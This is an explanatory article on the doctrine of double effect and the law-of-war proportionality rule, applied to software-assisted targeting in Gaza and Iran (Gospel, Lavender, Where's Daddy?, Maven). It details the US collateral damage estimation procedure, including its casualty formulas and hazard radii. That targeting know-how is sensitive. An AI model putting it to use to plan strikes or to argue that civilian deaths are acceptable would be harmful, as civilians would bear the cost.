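# Double effect and proportionality when software sets limits on civilian deaths in war

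## What double effect and the law of war require of a strike

In moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible, for a good enough reason, to cause a harm that one foresees but does not aim at, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. Philosophers have applied the doctrine to medicine, self-defence and war. The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, has a related rule called proportionality. It forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

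Both rules apply when an officer must decide whether to bomb an enemy fighter's home while he is there for the night with his wife, his mother and three children. The officer has the address and an aircraft within reach. A bomb large enough to be sure of killing the fighter will bring down the house, and the officer expects the five other people to die. The two rules overlap a good deal here, but an officer could satisfy one and break the other.

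### The four conditions of double effect

The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan gave the wording that philosophers still quote. According to Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, an article of 1949, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if all of these hold at once:

1. The act, taken by itself, is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
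3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a "proportionately grave reason" for allowing the bad effect.

The officer intends the fighter's death but only foresees the family's, since the plan would work just as well if they were at a neighbour's for the night. If killing an enemy fighter in war is permissible, which the doctrine itself does not settle, the case depends on the fourth condition. If the officer instead bombed the house to make other fighters fear for their own families, the family's deaths would be a means to his end, even though the bomb, the address and the number of dead were the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* has a standard pair of examples with this structure. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber hits a military target and foresees that civilians nearby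 will die. Defenders of the doctrine hold that the terror bomber acts wrongly and the tactical bomber permissibly, even if both are equally certain to kill the same number.

The fourth condition is what philosophers mean by moral proportionality. Most writers treat it as a comparison between the size of the harm and the size of the good, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the Catholic tradition's longer list of considerations includes how bad the effect is, how certain it is, how closely it follows from the act, how far it depends on the act, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. These considerations don't produce a single figure. Mangan warned that the principle is not "an inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and he admitted that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions.

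The absence of intent is only one of the doctrine's conditions, so the officer may have done wrong even if he did not mean to kill the children, though the doctrine is commonly misread as excusing him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who could not defend a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying that he only wanted to relieve the pain. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for a less harmful way. If the officer could wait until morning and strike the man alone on the road, he may not bomb the house. The political philosopher Michael Walzer goes further with a requirement he calls due care, under which soldiers must accept some risk or loss themselves to reduce the harm.

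### What Aquinas wrote

Writers usually trace the doctrine of double effect to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologica*. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, available in English from CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, Aquinas argues that one act may have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. A man who defends himself may both save his own life and kill his attacker. If he intends only to save his life, the act is not unlawful, unless he uses more violence than he needs, because then the act is "out of proportion to the end".

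The passage is the doctrine's most famous source, but it fits the officer's case imperfectly. The person killed in Aquinas's example is the attacker, whereas the children in the house have attacked nobody. Aquinas also holds that a private person may not intend to kill even in self-defence, but that a soldier fighting the enemy may, provided he acts for the public good and without private malice. On this account the officer may intend the fighter's death, but the article does not address the deaths of bystanders such as the family. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas's wider account of innocent life rules out causing the death of innocents in any foreseen way, whether or not the killer intends it. On that reading, Aquinas would have condemned the doctrine's most common use in war, which is to justify strikes that are expected to kill civilians.

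Scholars have long disagreed about whether Aquinas states the doctrine at all. The answer depends on what he means by the Latin verb *intendere*. If it covers only a person's ultimate end, then Aquinas lets the defender choose the attacker's death as a means to his own survival, which the modern doctrine prohibits. Vicente Alonso defended this reading in a 1937 dissertation. Mangan replied that Aquinas uses the same verb for officials who kill for the common good, and that those officials kill as a means, so the verb must cover means as well as ends. Mangan's reading seems to fit the text of the article better, though he conceded that the matter is not entirely clear. He also found no definite formulation of the principle before Aquinas, and no separate treatment of it in Aquinas or the other early theologians, who mention it only when discussing particular cases. Later moral handbooks gave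 it its present general form.

### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The legal rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, publishes the text. Four of the treaty's articles matter most for the officer.

Article 48 requires the warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Lawyers call this the principle of distinction. Under Article 51, civilians "shall not be the object of attack" except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

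Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is in doubt about a house to presume it is civilian. Article 50 has a similar presumption for people.

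In the officer's case, these rules apply before any weighing. If the man belongs to the enemy's armed forces, he is a lawful target even in bed, because combatants remain open to attack while eating or sleeping, as Trumbull (2023) explains in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*. If he is a civilian who sometimes takes up arms, he loses his protection only while he does so, and the officer may have no lawful target in the house. If the man merely sleeps there, the house remains a civilian object, and its destruction counts as harm along with the deaths.

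Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to kill or injure civilians incidentally, or to damage their property, and this harm, taken together, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 turns all this into duties for those who plan or decide on an attack, which lawyers call precautions. They must:

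- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it;
- refrain from an attack if they should expect excessive harm;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
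- where several targets would yield a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least.

These duties are separate from proportionality, and an attacker must meet both. Suppose this fighter is a senior commander, so five deaths would not be excessive. The strike is still unlawful if the officer had a smaller bomb that would have collapsed only one room, or could feasibly have waited an hour until the family was out. The article ends with a provision that nothing in it may be read as authorising an attack on civilians.

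### "Expected", "concrete and direct", "excessive"

The treaty does not define the key terms of the proportionality rule. In 2016 the ICRC and Université Laval gathered about twenty military, academic and government experts in Quebec to discuss them. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports their debates and views from court rulings, manuals and scholarship.

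Because the treaty refers to "expected" harm, reviewers must judge the officer on the information reasonably available to him at the time, without hindsight. A dozen states made declarations to this effect when they ratified the treaty. If he reasonably expected five deaths and twenty people turned out to be sheltering in the cellar, the result alone does not make the strike unlawful. A low death toll also does not excuse an attack whose expected toll was excessive. It is less clear which harms the officer must count. The Quebec experts debated whether to include mental harm, and how far to include indirect effects that follow later from the damage.

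The military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct". The ICRC's 1987 commentary takes this to mean an advantage that is substantial and relatively close, which excludes gains that are barely perceptible or appear only in the long term. Under a British military manual, a "pious hope" that the attack might eventually improve the situation is not enough. Lawyers generally agree that purely political, economic or psychological gains do not count as military, and one leading scholar, Michael Schmitt, excludes even forcing the enemy to the negotiating table. They disagree about which gains do count. The ICRC commentary includes only ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened, while others accept anything that directly helps one's own operations or hinders the enemy's.

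The likelihood of success belongs in the comparison too. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia argued in the Gotovina case that the advantage is the target's value relative to the chance of destroying it. In the officer's case, if there is only an even chance that the fighter is at home, the anticipated advantage falls by about half, but the expected harm to the family stays the same because they are in the house either way.

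Ten states have declared that they measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The usual example is the Allied bombing around the Pas de Calais in 1944, which made little sense locally but served as a deception before the landings in Normandy. Some writers would count the advantage from a whole military campaign. Others insist on a finite operation, because almost any strike contributes to something important if enough is counted, and the words "concrete and direct" would then restrict no one. The choice matters most for low-ranking targets. Killing one foot soldier offers little advantage by itself, but a commander can describe it as part of destroying a battalion.

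"Excessive" has no agreed measure. A 2006 Israeli manual states that "there is no set formula" for weighing civilian damage against military benefit, and a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia said this meant comparing "unlike quantities and values". Trumbull stresses that the law sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths in a single attack, and quotes the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, who holds that even extensive casualties need not be excessive if the advantage is great enough. Some cases are still clear. In the 2003 Galić judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal considered the shelling of a football match in a suburb of Sarajevo. The crowd of about 200 included a significant number of soldiers but also many children, and the judges found that anyone would expect excessive civilian harm. In doubtful cases, the ICRC commentary advises that the interests of civilians should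 prevail.

Criminal law has a higher threshold. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm will be "clearly excessive". The Quebec experts agreed that the word "clearly" applies only in criminal law. A strike can therefore violate the law of war even if the officer who ordered it could not be convicted.

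Courts and lawyers have also disagreed over whether attacks should be judged together or one at a time. In the Kupreškić judgment of 2000, the tribunal suggested that many attacks, each in the grey area between lawful and unlawful, might together breach international law because of their cumulative effect on civilians. A few months later, the committee on the NATO bombing disagreed, saying that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because there are many of them. This disagreement matters much more to an army that strikes hundreds of houses than to an officer considering one.

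### States outside the treaty

The Protocol had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The treaty itself does not bind these six states.

The rules apply to states outside the treaty as customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC's study of customary law lists proportionality as such a rule, both in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups. Trumbull, who was a legal adviser at the US mission in Geneva when he wrote, also treats proportionality as custom and notes that the United States accepts the principle of distinction in Article 48 as custom. The Pentagon's law of war manual discusses what counts as military advantage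 in much the same terms as the treaty's parties do.

Public argument about these states is therefore much more about whether they comply than about whether the rule applies to them. In August 2026 the US Department of Defense sent Congress its report on civilian casualties in 2025, which referred to "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". Human Rights Watch disputes that record in *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026).

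### Where the moral and legal tests come apart

Trumbull reports that most legal writers regard double effect as the moral basis of the proportionality rule, though he rejects the doctrine himself. Both double effect and the law of war forbid targeting civilians and require that incidental harm to them not be too great. But a philosopher who applies double effect examines what the agent is trying to do and by what means. A lawyer checks whether civilians were the object of the attack, and then mostly examines what a reasonable commander would have expected.

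Suppose an officer bombs the house to kill the fighter and also, privately, to terrify the street. The strike may well pass the law's proportionality test if a reasonable commander who wanted only to kill the fighter would have dropped the same bomb at the same hour. Under double effect the officer still acts wrongly, because the family's deaths are part of what he is trying to achieve. Another officer might never think about the family. He neither intends nor foresees their deaths, so a doctrine about foreseen harm hardly applies to him. The law does apply, since anyone in his position should have expected people to be at home at night. Aquinas addressed such a man in his next article, where he held that someone who kills by accident is guilty if he did not take sufficient care.

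The law and double effect also differ in which goods they weigh against civilian deaths. The law of war applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war, so an officer in an invading army may count the military advantage of a strike exactly as a defender may. Moral proportionality requires the aim to be actually good, and it is hard to see how progress in an unjust invasion could be. Conversely, ending a war a month sooner would be an enormous moral good, but it is usually too remote to count legally as a "concrete and direct" advantage.

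The law binds the warring party as well as the individual. Gisel records that the Quebec experts thought a party remains responsible if it puts an inexperienced commander in a position beyond his competence and a disproportionate attack results, even if the commander committed no crime. Double effect concerns one agent with one set of aims, so it is hard to apply when one group chooses the targets, another sets the rules of approval and someone else gives the order.

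### The numbers in a modern strike

Neither the four conditions nor the Protocol contains a figure, but modern targeting uses many, and three quantities recur. The casualty estimate is the number of civilians planners expect a strike to kill or injure, which is five in the officer's case. The military advantage is what the attacker expects to gain. It has no natural unit, though staffs often rank targets by importance. The casualty limit is the expected number of civilian deaths per strike above which an officer may not approve a strike alone. US documents call it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and Israeli sources call it a collateral damage degree. Commanders or governments set it as an internal rule about who may decide. If the limit for this class of target is three, the officer has to pass the decision up the chain of command. If it is ten, he may approve the strike himself,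 but he still has to judge whether five deaths would be excessive.

Software now handles much of this. Decision-support systems propose targets, estimate effects or rank options for the people who formally decide. In the officer's case, one such system might have put forward the man's name and address (nomination), and another might have produced the estimate of five and compared it with the limit. People chose the limit, and a person still gives the order.

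## How software nominates targets

The officer in the example already has the fighter's name and address. Intelligence staff used to spend much of their time finding such details, which limited how many people an army could attack. In Gaza from October 2023, and in Iran in 2026, software did a large part of this work.

Most of what the public knows about the Israeli systems comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published two investigations with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (2023) drew on seven current and former members of the intelligence services, and *Lavender* (2024) on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. For Kingsley's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including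 over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Most of them also spoke anonymously. The British defence institute RUSI noted in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

### Why the army needed more targets

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and raised the limit on civilian casualties. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers.

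According to +972 Magazine's sources, before a senior commander could be targeted, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and phone, and establish that he was at home at that moment. Staff could do this for a few dozen men, but not for tens of thousands, most of whom Israel had not tracked before the war. The military also had a "target bank" of militants and locations that analysts had already vetted. Eleven officers and officials told the Times that the air force went through much of it within days, and five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

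The decision to treat every fighter as a target therefore came first, and the army relied on software to carry it out. The software predated the war, and in 2019 the army had set up a division to produce targets with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that the division's machine generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with the 50 a year the army had at times produced there. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name. He described people as a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and explained how to build a "target machine".

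### The Gospel marks buildings

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. It cross-references phone conversations, satellite images, mobile phone signals and other sources, according to Kingsley. +972 Magazine's sources said the Gospel's recommendations include the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

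The Israeli military has publicly confirmed that it uses The Gospel. On 2 November 2023 it said the system produces targets "at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official said the resulting strikes did great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. A military web page from the same month, which The Washington Times (2024) cites, described the system's output as a recommendation that should match the identification a person makes.

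Former insiders described a less thorough check. One former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person checks each target before the attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. A former member of the target division said that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, and that their superiors judged them by how many they generated. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Nobody has published how many of those The Gospel proposed.

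### Lavender rates people

According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender's developers first fed it information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software then identified characteristics these people had in common, which engineers call features, and looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

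The Unit 8200 commander's book gives examples of features such a machine could use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. These are weak signs of militancy in a war. One of the officers pointed out that people in Gaza change phones all the time during fighting because they lose them or give them to relatives and friends.

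A high rating means a person resembles people the army had already labelled as militants, so mistakes in the labels carry over into the ratings. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to select civilians who communicate in similar ways. Officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

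Someone also has to choose the rating cut-off. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, whom the university introduced only as "Col. Yoav", said that his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold" and that humans make the decisions.

According to a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B., the cut-off changed during the war. On days when too few people scored above it, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and commanders shouted at his unit to bring them more targets. With a lower cut-off, the software marked more civil defence workers and police officers, who had not been targets the day before, though nothing about them had changed. B. said these people help the Hamas government but do not really endanger soldiers.

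B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population. Four officers gave +972 Magazine roughly the same figure. The number depended on the cut-off at the time, so it does not measure how many fighters there were, and it does not count the people the army attacked. Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000, according to an earlier +972 investigation, but Lavender also covers Islamic Jihad.

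### The 20-second check

The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender. They judged that 90 per cent had some affiliation with Hamas, and the army then let officers act on the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

The officers said that the only remaining identity check for suspected junior fighters was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Civilian deaths were estimated afterwards, in a separate step.

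This check would catch a mistake if a fighter's wife was using his phone, but not if he had given it to his son or older brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

Two of the officers defended the practice. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant does not justify an intelligence officer's time. B., who had himself lost people on 7 October, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving officer may well judge worse than a consistent rule does, but that doesn't mean nobody should look at the evidence behind a name. An officer could use the rating to decide whom to investigate and still read the file before approving a strike.

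### Where's Daddy? signals when a person is home

To attack someone on the list, the army also had to know where he was. The officers said that Israel's surveillance systems could easily link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house. Where's Daddy? was one of several programs that tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The officers said that the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easiest to find there. Human Rights Watch wrote more cautiously, in its September 2024 release *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, that the tool "purports to determine" when a target is in a particular place.

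In the first two weeks of the war, officers entered several thousand people into programs like this one, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that later "it was everyone". Relatively junior officers could add names. One of them added about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and later considered this a serious decision for someone at his level.

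The officers' dates are somewhat inconsistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two. Others said that the army approved relying on Lavender about two weeks into the war and expanded the tracking lists some weeks after that. They may have served in different units, or remembered different orders. By April 2024, the sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure.

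### The Israeli military's response

The Israeli military rejects most of this account. It answered +972 Magazine directly, and it gave its longest reply in a statement that the Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). Its main points were these:

- It has no kill list. Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".
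- It does not use AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. Its information systems are "auxiliary tools" that help analysts.
- An analyst must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful under international law and under the military's own stricter directives.
- Officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive.
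- It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The military also said that Hamas deliberately places its fighters and equipment among civilians, and +972 Magazine's sources partly agreed. They added that in the strikes they described, the army chose to hit men in homes that nobody was fighting from.

The Times investigation, published in December 2024, drew on many more people and supports part of each account. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team that Lavender was one of several databases holding the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants, which is close to the military's description. In one common method, software compared a phone's location with its owner's address and recorded the owner's calls when the two roughly matched. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls. At least eight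 officers said the amount of verification varied by unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough.

The military told the Times that officers always verified what the systems produced, and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. That may accurately describe its directives, but a unit under pressure for targets could still have skipped the check, and three officers are too few to show how many units did. The military's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the lecture at Tel Aviv University, where a serving commander described software that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The lecture suggests that the military did rate people, at least in 2021,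 but it doesn't show how analysts used the ratings after October 2023.

### The Maven Smart System

The main American decision-support system began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to detect and label objects and people in drone footage. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, Namir Shabibi examined the system's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm there.

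The software company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which has expanded well beyond drone footage. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports, and flags possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command uses the system and that officers see the results on a digital map. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI office, demonstrated targeting with Maven at a Palantir event in March 2026 and said that the same steps used to take hours. The Reuters report does not describe Maven as rating a whole population, which Lavender did.

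On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop obtained the memo and, in *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), quoted a former senior defence official who worried that the military might start "doing targeting off of it", whereas until then the system had proposed targets for people to review. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

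On 28 February, nine days before the memo, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor's (2026) analysis for Newsweek, reports that with Maven's help they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for the website Foreign Policy in Focus, Brian Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. He links to the Reuters report, but it mentions only "thousands" of strikes and does not give Maven's share.

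The scale of the campaign is much better established than the software's part in it. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's map. Hudson also reports that Maven worked with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to suggest coordinates and rank targets, but says this does not show that AI chose every target. The Pentagon has not disclosed what role, if any, AI played in the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war.

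### What is left for people to decide

In earlier wars the supply of targets limited the bombing. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The table compares the magazine's figures for Gaza with O'Connor's for Iran.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Length | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
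| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 days | about 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 days | about 190 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 days | about 100 to 120 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 days | about 135 |
| Gaza, first weeks of the 2023 war | 15,000 | 35 days | about 430 |
| Iran, first month of the 2026 war | 13,000 | about 30 days | about 430 |

Software and the order of 7 October, which widened the range of people whom officers could strike, both contributed to the increase in Gaza. The order would have been hard to carry out by the old methods. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working eight-hour shifts could get through 37,000 names in 26 days. At an hour a name, 100 officers working the same shifts would need more than six weeks. The first day in Iran averaged about one target every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once and may have prepared some of the targets before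 the war.

Speed also changes what the person approving a target knows. An officer who has built the case against a commander knows where the evidence is strong and where it is weak. When software supplies the name, the officer starts with a conclusion and has to look for reasons to reject it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the research group AI Now, illustrates this with a fictional case modelled on systems in use. A man scores seven out of ten, the cut-off, and an analyst has three minutes to review his social media posts, phone calls and movements. She can't verify the machine translations in that time, so she skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. Hudson argues that someone who sees only a final recommendation, and has seconds to decide, is not exercising independent judgment. He adds that software can determine which facts that person never sees.

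Lavender's rating expressed how likely a man was to be a militant. It did not measure what killing him would achieve, which the officer must weigh under the proportionality rule. A likely cook and a likely battalion commander could both score 90, so someone still has to judge how much a particular man matters. Several officers thought the junior men on the lists mattered very little, and one called them "garbage targets".

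Other decisions moved to an earlier stage, where a few people made them for thousands of cases at once. They decided whether to count ministry employees as militants in the training data, set the cut-off each day, and accepted a check of the target's sex as sufficient. An officer who hears a man's voice and approves the strike is applying all of these choices, and may not know that anyone made them. The Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine could name some of these choices. There is no comparable account of whether the American system, Maven, has thresholds or who sets them.

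In the Israeli units that +972 Magazine describes, an abundance of targets seems to have made officers less careful, though it could in principle have made them more so, because they lose little by refusing a doubtful target. Commanders wanted many strikes, and an officer who dropped one went straight on to another. "Because of the system, the targets never end," said C., one of the intelligence officers. "You have another 36,000 waiting."

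## How expected civilian deaths are calculated

To judge whether a strike on a named person at a known address is proportionate, an officer needs an estimate of who is within reach of the weapon and how many of them it will hurt. The US military makes this estimate with tables of weapon effects and of how many people typically occupy each kind of building. In Gaza, Israeli officers often relied on mobile phone activity to guess how many people had stayed in a district.

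### The American method

The public knows the American procedure, called the collateral damage estimation methodology, from two releases of one instruction: the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 revision, which has the same title. A 2021 version is now in force, so some details may have changed. The procedure consists of five questions:

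1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, or protected buildings and other objects, within the weapon's reach?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

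The calculations help with the middle three questions. The commander has to judge the military advantage, and whether the harm would be excessive, himself.

Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they mark out a hazard area around the target and search it, usually on aerial or satellite images, for civilians and civilian buildings. If they find none, they rate the target "low" and the strike can go ahead under that level's conditions. If they find any, they rate it "high" and move up a level, where the weapon is more restricted and the hazard area is usually smaller. For precision-guided weapons, the levels work like this:

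| Level | Weapon assumed | Main danger considered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Fragments hitting people outdoors |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of a broad type | Fragments hitting people outdoors |
| 3 | One particular warhead and fuze | Fragments, or debris if the warhead bursts underground or inside the target |
| 4 | One warhead, set to burst underground or inside the target | Blast damaging nearby buildings with people inside |
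| 5 | The weapon chosen at the earlier levels | The analyst estimates the number of casualties |

The size of the hazard area depends on the weapon's collateral effects radius. At the first three levels, this is the distance beyond which an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, it is the distance beyond which the blast should do less than 1 per cent structural damage to a building. A "low" rating therefore means the risk is below a chosen threshold, and some risk remains.

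The radius also allows for bombs that land slightly off target. Planners combine two errors, each stated as the distance within which 90 per cent of cases fall. One is how far the weapon lands from its aimpoint, and the other is how far the target's true position is from its recorded coordinates. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

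If these errors were 6 metres and 8 metres, for instance, the combined error would be 10 metres. A technical group adds this to the reach of each warhead's effects and publishes new tables of radii every year on a classified network.

The analyst can suggest changes to the attack that shrink the hazard area. A delayed fuze lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, so the ground or the target building absorbs the fragments, although the crater throws out debris. An explosion in the air does less damage to buildings but exposes people outdoors to more fragments. Most fragments fly forwards, so a pilot can approach from a direction that sends them away from a school. The analyst can also take account of walls that shield a neighbouring house, or move the aimpoint. Each restriction makes the attack harder for the pilot to carry out and may increase the danger to friendly forces. The Joint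 Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the procedure, presents the levels as a trade-off between these risks and the risk to civilians.

### The estimate at Level 5

The analyst estimates casualties only if these measures have failed to bring the rating down to "low", or if the target itself falls into a special category, such as a building that also serves civilians. For each affected building or outdoor space, the formula is:

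casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose half of a neighbouring 2,000-square-foot house lies within the radius, and the table gives six people per 1,000 square feet at night. The affected area is 1,000 square feet, so six people are at risk.

The casualty factor is the estimated share of people in the house whom the weapon will kill or injure, and analysts may use only two values. If any part of a house with six people in it lies in the inner half of the radius, the factor is 1.0 and the estimate is six. If the house lies only in the outer half, the factor is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5, and the analyst rounds up the final total to two. A small change of aimpoint can therefore cut the estimate by three-quarters before rounding, although the real danger presumably changes more gradually.

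The population figures come from tables that regional commands maintain for their own areas. The tables list building types such as schools, restaurants and apartment blocks, with separate figures for day, night and special events. They also separate middle-class town houses from those of poorer families. Analysts can replace a table's figure with observations of a particular building, which the military calls pattern-of-life data.

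For a target that also serves civilians, the factor is always 1.0, and the analyst counts everyone in the affected part as a civilian casualty unless intelligence shows otherwise. The fighter's house in the running example would probably fall under this rule. If the officer knows who is at home, the estimate is five casualties, all relatives.

The analyst then compares the day and night totals with the operation's casualty limit. If only the night total is above the limit, the analyst adds the restriction "Day attack only". If every total is above it, the target becomes "5 High", and the defence secretary or the president normally has to approve the strike. A "low" rating at Level 5 means that the estimate does not exceed the limit, so a strike that rates low in one campaign could rate high in another with a lower limit.

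Analysts can do all this by hand, but software speeds it up. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told the trade publication Defense Daily that the methodology is not an algorithm and that trained analysts have to enter the data into the tools. In 2019 the Air Force described one of these tools, DCiDE, as mandatory across the services for this kind of analysis. The Pentagon has not released any information on how well DCiDE works.

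### What the method leaves out

The instruction is fairly frank about its weaknesses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the method does not account for:

- weapons that malfunction, or that miss for reasons nobody foresaw;
- people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians and drivers;
- secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off stored ammunition.

The tables also assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but a weapon's effects can reach significantly farther on flat, open ground. Debris driven by the blast injures people in buildings, but its effects had not been "characterized" in 2009 or 2015.

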